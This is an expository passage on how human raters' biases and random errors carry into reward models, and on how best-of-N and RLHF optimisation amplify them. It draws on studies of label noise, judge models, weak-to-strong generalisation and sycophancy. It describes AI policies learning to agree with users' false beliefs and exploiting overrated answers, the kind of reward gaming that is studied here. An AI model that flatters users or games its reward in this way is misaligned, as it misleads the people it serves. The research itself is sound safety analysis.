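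The speed-up depends on the two tasks sharing useful features. Training on ratings from buyers who never learn about cheaper televisions may not teach the model to represent price at all, which would leave it with fewer useful features when it learns from the correct labels.

### Errors placed by an adversary

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) consider the worst case, where an adversary controls a fraction β of the examples, knows the correct rule and can see what the learner is doing. A seller who floods the shop with fake late ratings is close to such an adversary.

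Their proof has the adversary make two different rules look equally good. Suppose the two rules give opposite answers on a fraction ε of honest cases. Honest evidence for the correct rule arrives at a rate of (1 − β)ε, and the adversary produces fake evidence for the other rule at a rate of β. When the two rates are equal, the data looks the same whichever rule is correct, so no learner can tell them apart. Solving for β gives the limit:

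β < ε / (1 + ε).

For a learner to get 90% of cases right (ε = 0.1), the adversary must control less than 9.1% of the examples. More data doesn't raise this limit. If the same share of labels were wrong at random, the learner would need only about 50% more labels than it would with no errors. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) also states that a learner can reach any accuracy under random flips, but that under adversarial noise its error essentially can't fall below the noise rate.

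This limit is usually too pessimistic for human feedback, because most evaluators aren't trying to mislead anyone. But the adversary causes harm by concentrating errors where they favour one wrong rule, and a misconception shared by most evaluators can unintentionally concentrate errors in the same way.

### Models that learn the average

The theorems so far concern a model that gives one of two answers. Such a model can still learn the right answer when a minority of its labels are biased. A reward model outputs a number, and if it learns from ratings by minimising squared error, even a minority of biased ratings will shift that number.

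Let m be the model's prediction for a given input. The split of error into bias and noise works here too, with m in place of the true value:

average squared error = variance of the ratings + (mean rating − m)².

The model can change only the last term, which is zero when m equals the mean rating. A model with unlimited data from such evaluators would therefore predict 6 for the television advice that was worth 4 but got a mean rating of 6.

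Suppose seven evaluators in ten correctly rate some advice 4, and the other three are impressed by its confident tone and rate it 9. A model trained to minimise squared error would learn the mean, 5.5, and so overrate the advice by 1.5 points although most evaluators were right. Minimising absolute error instead would lead the model to the median, which is 4. The median isn't always better, because if three evaluators noticed a flaw that the other seven missed, it wouldn't reflect their lower ratings.

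Comparisons have the same problem. In the earlier example, strain affected only half of the labels but still raised the validating answer's score. A bias held by a minority is harmless to a classifier with a cut-off at one half, but it directly changes a reward.

### The massive-label-noise experiments

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested how many wrong labels an image classifier could tolerate in its training data. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images, added copies with random labels, and evaluated the classifier on correctly labelled test images.

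| Task | Random labels per correct one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | over 90% |
| Small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 10 | over 85% |
| Photographs in many classes (ImageNet) | 5 | over 70%, counting any of the top five guesses |

In the digit experiment, only about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with 10 expected by chance. The random labels pushed the network in all directions and mostly cancelled out, while the slight surplus of correct ones kept pushing the same way. Accuracy fell somewhat as the noise rose, but this seems to result from limited data. When Rolnick and colleagues simulated averaging over unlimited examples at every training step, the decline disappeared.

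The amount of data needed grew roughly as the theory predicts. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Including the random labels, the total rose from about 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of about 23. The theory predicts a factor of 21.5, because the data needed grows with the inverse square of the correct label's lead over chance, which fell from 1/11 to 1/51.

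In another experiment, closer to human error, Rolnick and colleagues used 20 noisy labels for each correct one and skewed the wrong labels toward particular digits, including those a network most easily confuses with the correct digit. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. When the two were equally frequent, accuracy dropped to roughly half.

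These experiments became evidence in an argument about human feedback. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, argued in 2022 that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He claimed that a model that learns faithfully from their ratings will also learn the errors, and that a system that maximises the ratings will find the cases that trigger those errors.

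One reply cites Rolnick and colleagues, whose classifiers performed only slightly worse as regular, easily described errors, such as labelling many ones as sevens, became more common. If that carries over to more capable systems, biased ratings should make them somewhat worse but not cause a catastrophe.

The experiments never made a wrong label more common than the right one. They stopped when the two were equally common, and accuracy had already collapsed by then. If the wrong label had been more common, the network would presumably have learned to label ones as sevens. The result that seems to reassure developers therefore predicts that a model will learn the wrong answer wherever most raters give it.

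The theorems support this answer. Zhu and colleagues' floor consists of exactly the cases in which the likeliest label is wrong, and the 2017 experiments don't test such cases. The accuracy score also doesn't show the full effect of milder biases, because it counts only the network's top guess. If 20% of images of ones are labeled seven, a well-trained network should give seven a probability of about 20% and still score as correct. A reward model passes that 20% on to the policy trained on its scores.

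The reply is right that a high rate of wrong labels, even regular ones, needn't ruin a classifier, and that a model can learn some errors without the result being catastrophic, since that depends on what a policy does with them. Both sides also cite experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. How much of the floor applies to human feedback is still an empirical question. The digit experiments can't answer it, because the researchers generated the errors themselves and no error depended on the particular image. Zhu and colleagues' estimate of 4% comes from real people, but they were naming objects in photographs and could see the evidence they needed. Buyers judging a chatbot's advice may be missing a fact that would change their minds.

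## Training a model to predict a later judgment

A developer that can't wait a month for ratings can train a model to predict them. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that such a model can be more accurate than the person whose judgments it was trained on, because it leaves out the person's inconsistency. But it keeps any mistaken rule the person follows.

### Models of judges

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, 861 psychiatric patients seemed, based on eleven personality-test scores per patient. Goldberg could check these ratings against diagnoses that clinics had already made.

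For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that multiplies every test score by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the diagnoses. The average psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average formula's had 0.31. In 86% of cases, the formula predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist whose ratings it was fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, 72% of them still predicted better than their psychologists.

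An equation from earlier research on judgment explains where the gain comes from:

judge's accuracy = G × E × S + N.

- E is the correlation that the best possible formula of this type achieves with the diagnoses (0.46).
- G is the correlation between the judge's formula and that best formula (0.68).
- S is the correlation between the judge's formula and the judge's actual ratings (0.77).
- N is the contribution of any real skill that a weighted sum can't express (just under 0.05).

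These averages give 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.05, or about 0.29, close to the observed 0.28. Replacing the psychologist with the formula sets S to 1 and N to 0, which leaves G × E = 0.31. The formula's perfect consistency adds about 0.07, and losing the skill represented by N subtracts a little under 0.05.

The replacement does not change G. If a psychologist gives too much weight to one of the test scores, so does the formula. With the right weights, the formula would have reached 0.46, so these psychologists lost far more accuracy through their weights than they could gain from perfect consistency. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a model of several judges will also use a poor strategy if the judges share "common misconceptions" about the evidence. The formula would also copy a tendency to rate every patient as more psychotic than they are, and that error wouldn't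 show in these correlations.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to it had only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula could remove little more, and it lost some of the psychologists' skill. A developer who can afford a large panel for every output therefore shouldn't expect a simple model of the panel to be more accurate than the panel, though the model would be much cheaper.

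Did the formulas succeed because they captured the judges' expertise? Robyn Dawes, a psychologist, doubted it. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared them with formulas whose weights were random, except that each variable counted in the sensible direction (higher grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour). The table gives average correlations with the correct answer:

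| Task | Judge | Formula fitted to the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, predicted by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, predicted by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
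| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining the information. On this account, the gain comes mostly from applying any sensible formula consistently. The judges' weights were worse than equal weights in all five tasks, and an accurate model of a judge reproduces those weights.

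In the task with the professors, the "correct answer" was itself a delayed judgment, a rating that University of Oregon professors gave each student about one and a half to four and a half years after admission. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college predicted these ratings much better than the admissions committee had, although only 23 students had comparable committee ratings. The study doesn't show whether the professors were right about the students.

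Dawes also describes a study by Einhorn in which doctors' overall judgments would have been a poor training target. The doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to survival times using the recorded features did predict survival. A model trained to reproduce the overall ratings could have matched them closely and still predicted survival very poorly.

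Researchers have applied Goldberg's kind of analysis widely. Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008) draws on 249 task environments from about five decades of research. In a smaller meta-analysis by Kaufmann (2016), models outperformed the people they imitated in 42 of 52 tasks. This advantage can depend on how the inputs are scaled, though. Dawes reports that 43 loan officers were correct 74% of the time when predicting which firms would go bankrupt, while the formulas imitating them were correct 72% of the time. When Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial ratios before fitting the formulas, most of the formulas outperformed the officers they imitated.

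These formulas combine a few numbers. A language model can read the whole transcript and learn much more complicated rules, so it should capture more of the judge's skill, but it can also learn more of the judge's quirks.

### Slow judgments and true answers

In their early attempt to predict slow judgments, Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Alongside the political statements, they used Fermi questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, which call for a rough calculation. Volunteers gave the probability that each statement was true. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it and then another 180 to revise it again, and they weren't allowed to look anything up.

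The algorithms had to predict a particular person's final, slow answer to a particular question. Evans and colleagues scored them by the average squared difference between the predicted and actual probability, and added some artificial predictors for comparison:

| Predictor | Error on political statements | Error on Fermi questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |
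| People's average answer to true statements, or to false ones | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Best trained algorithm | 0.123 | 0.098 |

A predictor that always gave the correct answer with full confidence was far worse at predicting volunteers' final judgments than one that always predicted 50%. If a statement is true and a volunteer ends up 60% sure of it, the first predictor is off by 0.4, for a squared error of 0.16, while the second is off by 0.1, for a squared error of 0.01. Predicting the truth does better only when volunteers end up more than 75% sure of the right answer, and often they didn't.

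The predictor in the third row was also given each statement's truth value, but used it to predict what people typically say. It had the lowest error on the political statements, though this was only 18% lower than the error from always predicting 50%. Most of the variation in people's considered answers was unrelated to whether the statement was true.

On the Fermi questions, the best algorithm beat that predictor without access to the correct answers. It relied mainly on how other people had answered the same question. This works partly because people are unsure about the same questions and partly because they get the same ones wrong. On some questions the volunteers' average error was above 0.25, worse than if they had answered 50% every time. An algorithm would have lost points on such a question by predicting the right answer.

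Predicting a judgment is a different task from predicting the truth, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, YouTube compares predicted survey answers with real ones, which measures only how well its model predicts judgments.

Evans and colleagues consider their dataset a poor testing ground. The slow answers were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. They also had trouble telling differences between people from noise. When they ranked volunteers by accuracy on half of the Fermi data and checked the ranking on the other half, they couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally accurate.

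When Evans and colleagues hid the slow answer in 97% of the training examples, the lowest error rose only from 0.123 to 0.127 on political statements and from 0.098 to 0.112 on Fermi questions. This looks encouraging for developers with few slow judgments. But fast answers can replace slow ones only to the extent that the two are alike, and here they were too similar to test how well the method works when they differ. If buyers change their minds after a month, as they did about the false 8K claim, their immediate ratings would be a much worse substitute.

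The algorithm with the best results on most of these tests also did not use the wording of the question, so it had no basis for a prediction until someone had answered. This is a serious problem for training, because a policy keeps producing new outputs that no one has judged. Language models have since removed this limitation, because they can predict a judgment from the content of the output.

### Errors that a strong model can imitate

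In the dispute over human feedback, both sides cite experiments by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The researchers, at OpenAI, used a weak model as a stand-in for a fallible human evaluator. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a stronger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. Their main measure is

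gap recovered = (student − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

If the weak model gets 60% right, the student 70%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap. This is the gap between the weaker model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a loss term that encourages confident predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80%, so a model can avoid some of the errors in the labels it was trained on. But the results were particularly poor for reward modelling, where the model learns which chatbot answers people prefer.

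Burns and colleagues also tested how the results depend on the kind of mistake, in experiments that bear directly on bias and noise. They took a language model's internal representation of science questions, a long list of numeric features. The weak classifier could use only the first part of the list, while the student could use all of it. The student could therefore imitate the weak classifier perfectly, mistakes included. They compared three sets of labels:

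| Labels used to train the student | Result |
|---|---|
| The weak classifier's answers | Little improvement on the weak classifier |
| Correct answers with random flips, equally accurate overall | Student much more accurate than its labels |
| A weak classifier's answers with random flips added | Student about as accurate as that classifier before the flips |

When trained on the weak classifier's own answers, the student agreed with the labels more often than the labels were correct, so it was copying some of the classifier's mistakes. The mixed labels are the closest of the three sets to real human judgments, which contain both random and systematic error. When trained on these, the student filtered out the random flips but not the classifier's mistakes. Goldberg's formulas similarly removed the inconsistency from psychologists' judgments but kept the rule the psychologists were using.

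The researchers then trained full language models, called students, on several sets of labels that had the same error rate but mistakes in different places. In one set the mistakes were random, and in another they fell on the longest questions. The students' improvement over their labels varied widely between sets. They quickly learned the mistakes on long questions. When the mistakes came from a real weak model, students often became more accurate at first and then started to copy the mistakes as training continued.

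In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues gave the weak model's answer in a sentence added to every question, so copying the label took no skill. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the extra loss term.

In the main experiments, the strongest students copied the weak model's mistakes less than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human mistakes. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may represent human opinions, including mistaken ones, much better than it represents the mistakes of a small language model. If so, human errors would be easier to imitate, and these results are too optimistic about training on human labels.

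The experiments don't settle this, because none of their weak labels came from people, but the warning is plausible. By 2026, researchers had trained language models to predict several kinds of deliberate human judgment, often from a few thousand examples or fewer.

### Journals, justices and expert raters

Academic journals leave a large record of deliberate judgments. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models to predict which of four prestige tiers of journal had published a study. The input was only a short description of the research question and the theory behind it. They used roughly 2,100 to 5,600 training examples for each of eight fields and tested the models on papers published after June 2025. The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology,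 compared with 25% for guessing.

In management research, Gong and colleagues gave the same test to 48 journal editors and editorial board members. Individually, they were right 36.2% of the time, and their majority answer was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties. The best trained model was right 59.2% of the time. Eleven general-purpose models, which had instructions but no training on journal records, averaged 31.1%.

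The comparison is only weak evidence that the trained model has better taste than the editors. Each description got only about three expert ratings, so the "majority" was often two people. The editors also didn't see the methods and results, which they would normally read. Most importantly, the correct answer was by definition the tier of the journal. If leading journals prefer fashionable topics, a model can score well by recognising those topics, while an editor who spots a good idea that the journals undervalued is marked wrong.

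Some follow-up tests suggest that the models learned conventions along with whatever they learned about quality. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 was right 46.7% of the time on the new papers, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on recent papers. The first model placed about 50% too many papers in the top tier, apparently because journals had become more selective. When Gong and colleagues cut the descriptions down to a short statement of the idea, the accuracy of a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so its predictions depended much less on how the authors had framed their work.

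None of these tests separates good judgment from copied bias, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought. The models' confidence doesn't separate the two either. The most confident tenth of predictions were right 94.6% of the time on average, but a model should be most confident where journals' decisions are most predictable, and either a consistent prejudice or a sound standard can make them predictable.

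With courts, copying the bias can be the whole point. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a model to predict whether each justice of the US Supreme Court would vote to reverse or affirm a lower court's decision. It learned from cases in the terms from 2010 to 2023, using the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral arguments. Stiglitz tested it on the term that began in October 2024:

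| Predictor | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 74% | 82% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Crowd of human forecasters | 81% | 76% |

The crowd could also use news and commentary until the decision. The term had fewer than sixty cases, so the model's lead was only about five cases over "always reverse" and three or four over the crowd. The crowd predicted individual votes better than the model did, and that result is more reliable.

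If a justice tends to favour a certain kind of party, a lawyer wants the forecast to include that tendency. The test measures how well the model predicts the justices' votes, not whether those votes were legally correct. The model was right in 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to issue its most controversial decisions. Stiglitz suggests that these cases divide the justices along ideological and other lines that a model can easily predict. A developer who used such a model to reward a legal assistant would be training the assistant to please the nine justices whose votes the model predicts.

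Expert ratings of arguments are harder to interpret, because philosophy has no recorded outcomes to compare them with. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, to predict an expert's ratings of critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy. Because such ratings are uncertain, the training penalised small errors much less than large ones.

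The researchers measured error as the weighted share of critique pairs that the model ranked in a different order from the experts. On one split of the data, the error fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after three passes through the training data. It was 0.053 after twelve passes through a slightly smaller set of 262 critiques. Across five splits, three passes closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model.

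Most of the improvement came from lower scores for bad critiques that the model had overrated. In one of the test sets, experts considered some of the AI-written critiques nearly worthless. Before training, the model scored 29% of these at 0.9 or higher out of 1, and after training it scored none of them that high. The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers had the critiques reworded, which suggests that it hadn't merely learned to give low scores to the way AI models write.

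That check rules out a model that had memorised the original wording, but not one that had copied a bias from the experts, because a reworded critique still makes the same argument. If the experts undervalue arguments from a rival school of philosophy, a model that has learned to do the same will mark those arguments down whatever their wording. Ratings from philosophers of the rival school would be a better test, though only for biases that the two schools don't share.

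In Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (2026), researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater trained a model to sort and trim documents as the firm's investors would. It agreed with the investors 84.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the best general-purpose model. The first training labels had come from non-experts and were often wrong. To find the bad ones without having experts re-judge every label, the researchers trained a model on these labels and asked experts to re-judge only the cases where the model's answer differed from the label. This method can miss a systematic error in the labels, because the model can learn to repeat the error and so agree with the wrong label.

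Having experts review only the articles where the model disagreed with the non-experts' labels is a sensible way to find isolated mistakes, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a label that fits no pattern. But if the non-experts had consistently treated one kind of unimportant article as important, the model would have learned to do the same. Its answers would have matched the labels, and the experts would never have seen those articles. The final comparison with the investors' own labels could expose such a mistake, unless the investors had made it too. Finding a mistake they shared would take evidence other than their judgments, such as whether the documents they chose led to better investments.

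## How optimisation amplifies a shared bias

A reward model that slightly overrates one kind of answer does little harm if it is only used to score answers. The harm grows when a developer uses the scores to choose which answers customers see, because overrated answers are especially common among those with the highest scores.

A developer can use the scores for best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers to a question and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning instead uses the scores to change the policy itself. With either method, the developer controls the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the process favours high scores. In best-of-N sampling, a larger N means more pressure.

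### When training makes a trait more common

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the exact condition under which optimisation makes a trait more common. It focuses mainly on sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. For example, a customer may wrongly believe that a television has 8K resolution, and the chatbot can either agree or correct the mistake.

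Training usually rewards high scores but penalises the policy for moving far from where it started. The policy maximises

average reward − KL / β.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy's outputs differ from those of the starting policy, and is zero if they don't differ at all. β is the optimisation pressure, and a large β makes it cheap to move away. The best possible policy under this rule multiplies the starting probability of each answer y by an exponential weight:

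new probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(βr̂(y)) / Z.

Here r̂(y) is the reward model's score, and Z is the average of e^(βr̂) under the starting policy. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Let g(y) be 1 if answer y agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of g is the share of agreeing answers. Write E for an average under the starting policy. The old share is E[g] and the new share is E[g·e^(βr̂)] / Z. Since Z is E[e^(βr̂)], the difference is

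change in share = (E[g·e^(βr̂)] − E[g]·E[e^(βr̂)]) / Z = Cov(g, e^(βr̂)) / Z.

Z is always positive, so agreement becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the exponential of the reward under the starting policy. The formula doesn't include true utility, and the same condition applies to any other trait that g could measure, such as length or a confident tone.

A small bias in the labels can have a large effect. Suppose that evaluators who compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. The usual preference formula then gives agreeing answers a score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get the other, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. For a policy that starts out agreeing 20% of the time:

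| β | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 10 | 94% |

The evaluators preferred agreement only slightly, but under strong pressure the policy agrees almost every time.

Optimisation can increase agreement only if the policy already agrees some of the time. If a yes-or-no trait appears in a share p of the policy's responses at the start, the change in that share is proportional to p(1 − p), which is zero if the policy always or never agrees. A model that almost always gives the same answer about the television's resolution, whatever the customer believes, will therefore change little.

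### Weak pressure, strong pressure and best-of-N

When β is small, e^(βr̂) is close to 1 + βr̂, and the result simplifies to

change in share ≈ β Cov(g, r̂) = β p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

With β = 0.1, the increase in the example is 0.1 × 0.16 × 0.41, or about 0.65 percentage points. Under weak optimisation pressure, only the difference between the two average rewards matters.

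Strong optimisation pressure gives more weight to answers with exceptionally high scores, which can reverse the direction of change. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, and invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose half of the starting answers agree and score 1. The other half are corrections, of which nine in ten score 0 and the tenth, which is very well explained, scores 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and at β = 0.5 their share rises from 50% to 55%. But their share is 48% at β = 1 and only 15% at β = 2, because the few excellent corrections now dominate. Agreement can also increase under a reward model that scores corrections higher on average, if it gives a few flattering answers extremely high scores. A developer who checks only average scores would miss both effects.

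Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule. Let U(y) be the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than y. The other N − 1 answers all score lower than y with probability U(y)^(N−1), if there are no ties, and any of the N answers could be the winner. This leads to

change in share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

A larger N puts more weight on the very top of the ranking. In the extreme case where every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, the winner agrees whenever at least one of the N answers does. If 20% of answers agree, 59% of winners agree when N = 4 and 97% when N = 16.

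### How evaluators' preferences enter the reward

Comparing two agreeing answers can't show whether evaluators like agreement. Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing and one correcting answer, can do so. Shapira and colleagues summarise the evaluators' bias on these pairs as

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability that evaluators choose the agreeing answer in a given pair. With unlimited data, and if the preference formula describes the evaluators' choices correctly, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals B.

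The win rate alone can be misleading. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but B is about −0.09 because the tenth answer's lopsided losses outweigh the other nine's small advantage. If evaluators' choices don't fit the formula, B and the reward gap can have opposite signs, though a large enough B still guarantees a gap in the same direction.

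This bias favours whatever the user believes, so balancing the topics doesn't remove it. Even if a dataset contained equal numbers of customers who think a television has 8K and who think it doesn't, the reward model could still learn to favour answers that agree with each customer.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the false belief will prefer answers that confirm it. They didn't test this, but it matters for delayed judgments because these often come from the customer who asked the question, who may still hold the false belief.

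### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a hint of what the user believed. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and wrongly guesses that it can. In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

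Agreeing answers had a higher average score than corrective ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the rate was similar for all three reward models. On the other prompts, corrective answers scored higher on average, so optimisation should make a model less sycophantic there.

Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N sampling to another model's answers. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. This model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

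The best-of-N result is reassuring about the theory but not very surprising, because the same reward model measured the gaps and chose the winners. The 30–40% figure is more informative, though style may have affected it. The researchers produced the agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user, which may have made them warmer or more assertive, and a reward model might like that tone regardless of the agreement. They also didn't trace the gaps back to the human comparisons behind each reward model. (They derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification, but didn't test it.)

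### The best of 100 answers

How does a shared bias compare with random error? An example with normally distributed quantities gives exact numbers. Let Q be the true quality of an answer, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let S be its score, also with mean 0. If Q and S are jointly normal, the average quality of answers with score s is

s × Cov(Q, S) / Var(S).

The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The winning score therefore averages 2.51 × SD(S), where SD is the standard deviation, and the winner's true quality averages

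2.51 × Cov(Q, S) / SD(S).

With a perfect score, S = Q, the winner's quality averages 2.51. Adding an independent random error with variance 1 leaves the covariance at 1 but raises the variance of the score to 2, so that average falls to 2.51 / √2, or about 1.77.

Suppose instead that evaluators share a taste for a confident tone and that weak answers tend to be the confident ones. Let F measure confidence, with variance 1 and a correlation of −0.6 with quality, and let the score be S = Q + 2F. Then

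Cov(Q, S) = 1 + 2 × (−0.6) = −0.2, and
Var(S) = 1 + 4 + 2 × 2 × (−0.6) = 2.6.

The winner's true quality averages 2.51 × (−0.2) / √2.6, or about −0.31.

| Score | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Quality plus random error | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Quality plus twice the confidence | 4.04 | −0.31 |

The developer would do better to pick an answer at random, which gives an average quality of 0, than to use the biased score. Yet the answers chosen with the biased score also have the highest scores. Choosing from more answers makes the biased result worse. The top-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average quality of −0.40 with the biased score, compared with 2.29 with the random error.

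Increasing the number of evaluators per answer to nine raises the average quality of the winner from 1.77 to 2.38 if their errors are independent. If all nine share the taste for confidence, the average stays at −0.31.

A shared bias doesn't always do this much damage. If confidence were unrelated to quality, the winner's average quality would be 1.12 even with the same double weight on confidence. With the correlation at −0.6, choosing by score lowers quality only if the weight on confidence exceeds about 1.67 (1/0.6). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the limiting case, in which the error is the same for every output. Five evaluators who overrate every answer by 2 points still rank the answers correctly, so the bias doesn't affect selection.

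Random error does create a false impression of success, though. The winner in the second row of the table scores 3.55 but is worth only 1.77. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement as

(1 − h²) × the winner's lead in score over the average,

where h² is the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. Here h² is one half, so half of the apparent gain is luck. Animal breeders use the same fraction to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage the next generation will inherit.

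### How noise becomes a fixed mistake

In the best-of-100 example, each answer gets its own random error. A reward model, by contrast, learns from a limited number of noisy labels, and once its training ends, it makes the same error each time it scores the same answer.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of shopping advice, all equally good, and a reward model scores each kind by averaging four ratings. If the random error in a single rating has a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in each average has a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring kind will appear about 1.6 points better than average (3.24 × 0.5) by chance, and a policy trained on the scores will learn to give that advice all the time. Scoring the advice again won't reveal the error, because the reward model will return the same score. With 400 ratings of each kind, the false advantage would be only 0.16 points.

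So random error in the labels has become systematic error in the reward model, even though the evaluators shared no bias. If the overrated advice is actually bad, the error is a systematic false positive that the policy can learn to exploit. Noise in human judgments can therefore be harmful under optimisation, although enough data can still reduce the damage.

Testing the reward model's average accuracy may not reveal the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate and calibrated on its data but badly wrong about the option it rates highest. None of that option's predicted benefit is real. The model's errors are concentrated where it has little data, and optimisation selects an option from that region.

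### Label noise in AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on language models that separated label noise from other causes of overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising but the quality of the outputs starts to fall. The experiment used language models as cheap substitutes for human evaluators and compared the results with those from real human labels.

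Optimisation with human labels first improved the outputs and then made them worse. The outputs showed no such decline with a single GPT-4 evaluator that always gave the same verdict on the same comparison, even when the researchers chose the best of 1,024 answers. To reproduce the human pattern, they used a pool of 13 simulated evaluators and reversed 25% of the labels at random.

| Labels | Overoptimisation |
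|---|---|
| Human evaluators | Yes |
| One consistent GPT-4 evaluator | No |
| 13 simulated evaluators, no random reversals | No |
| One GPT-4 evaluator, with random reversals | Apparently, but weaker than with 13 evaluators |
| 13 simulated evaluators, with random reversals | Yes |

Label noise accounted for most of the effect. Reversing 17.5% of the labels didn't produce a decline, but reversing 25% did, and the decline generally grew with the share of labels reversed.

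The noise also affected how people rated the trained models. Human judges preferred the starting model's answers to a reference model's 44% of the time. This rose to 50% after reinforcement learning on the consistent GPT-4 labels, but did not improve after training on the noisy simulated labels, when it was 43%.

These results fit the older theory of random label errors, under which a learner needs about four times as many labels when 25% of them are wrong. Dubois and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed, so their reward models were in effect short of data.

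In the comparison that gave the clean result for GPT-4, GPT-4 both supplied the training labels and judged the final answers, so any consistent bias it had would have counted as quality. Biases that evaluators shared certainly had an effect elsewhere in the experiments. People preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time and simulated evaluators 64% of the time. Choosing the best of 16 answers roughly doubled their average length, from 278 to 570 characters.

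### Overoptimisation without noisy labels

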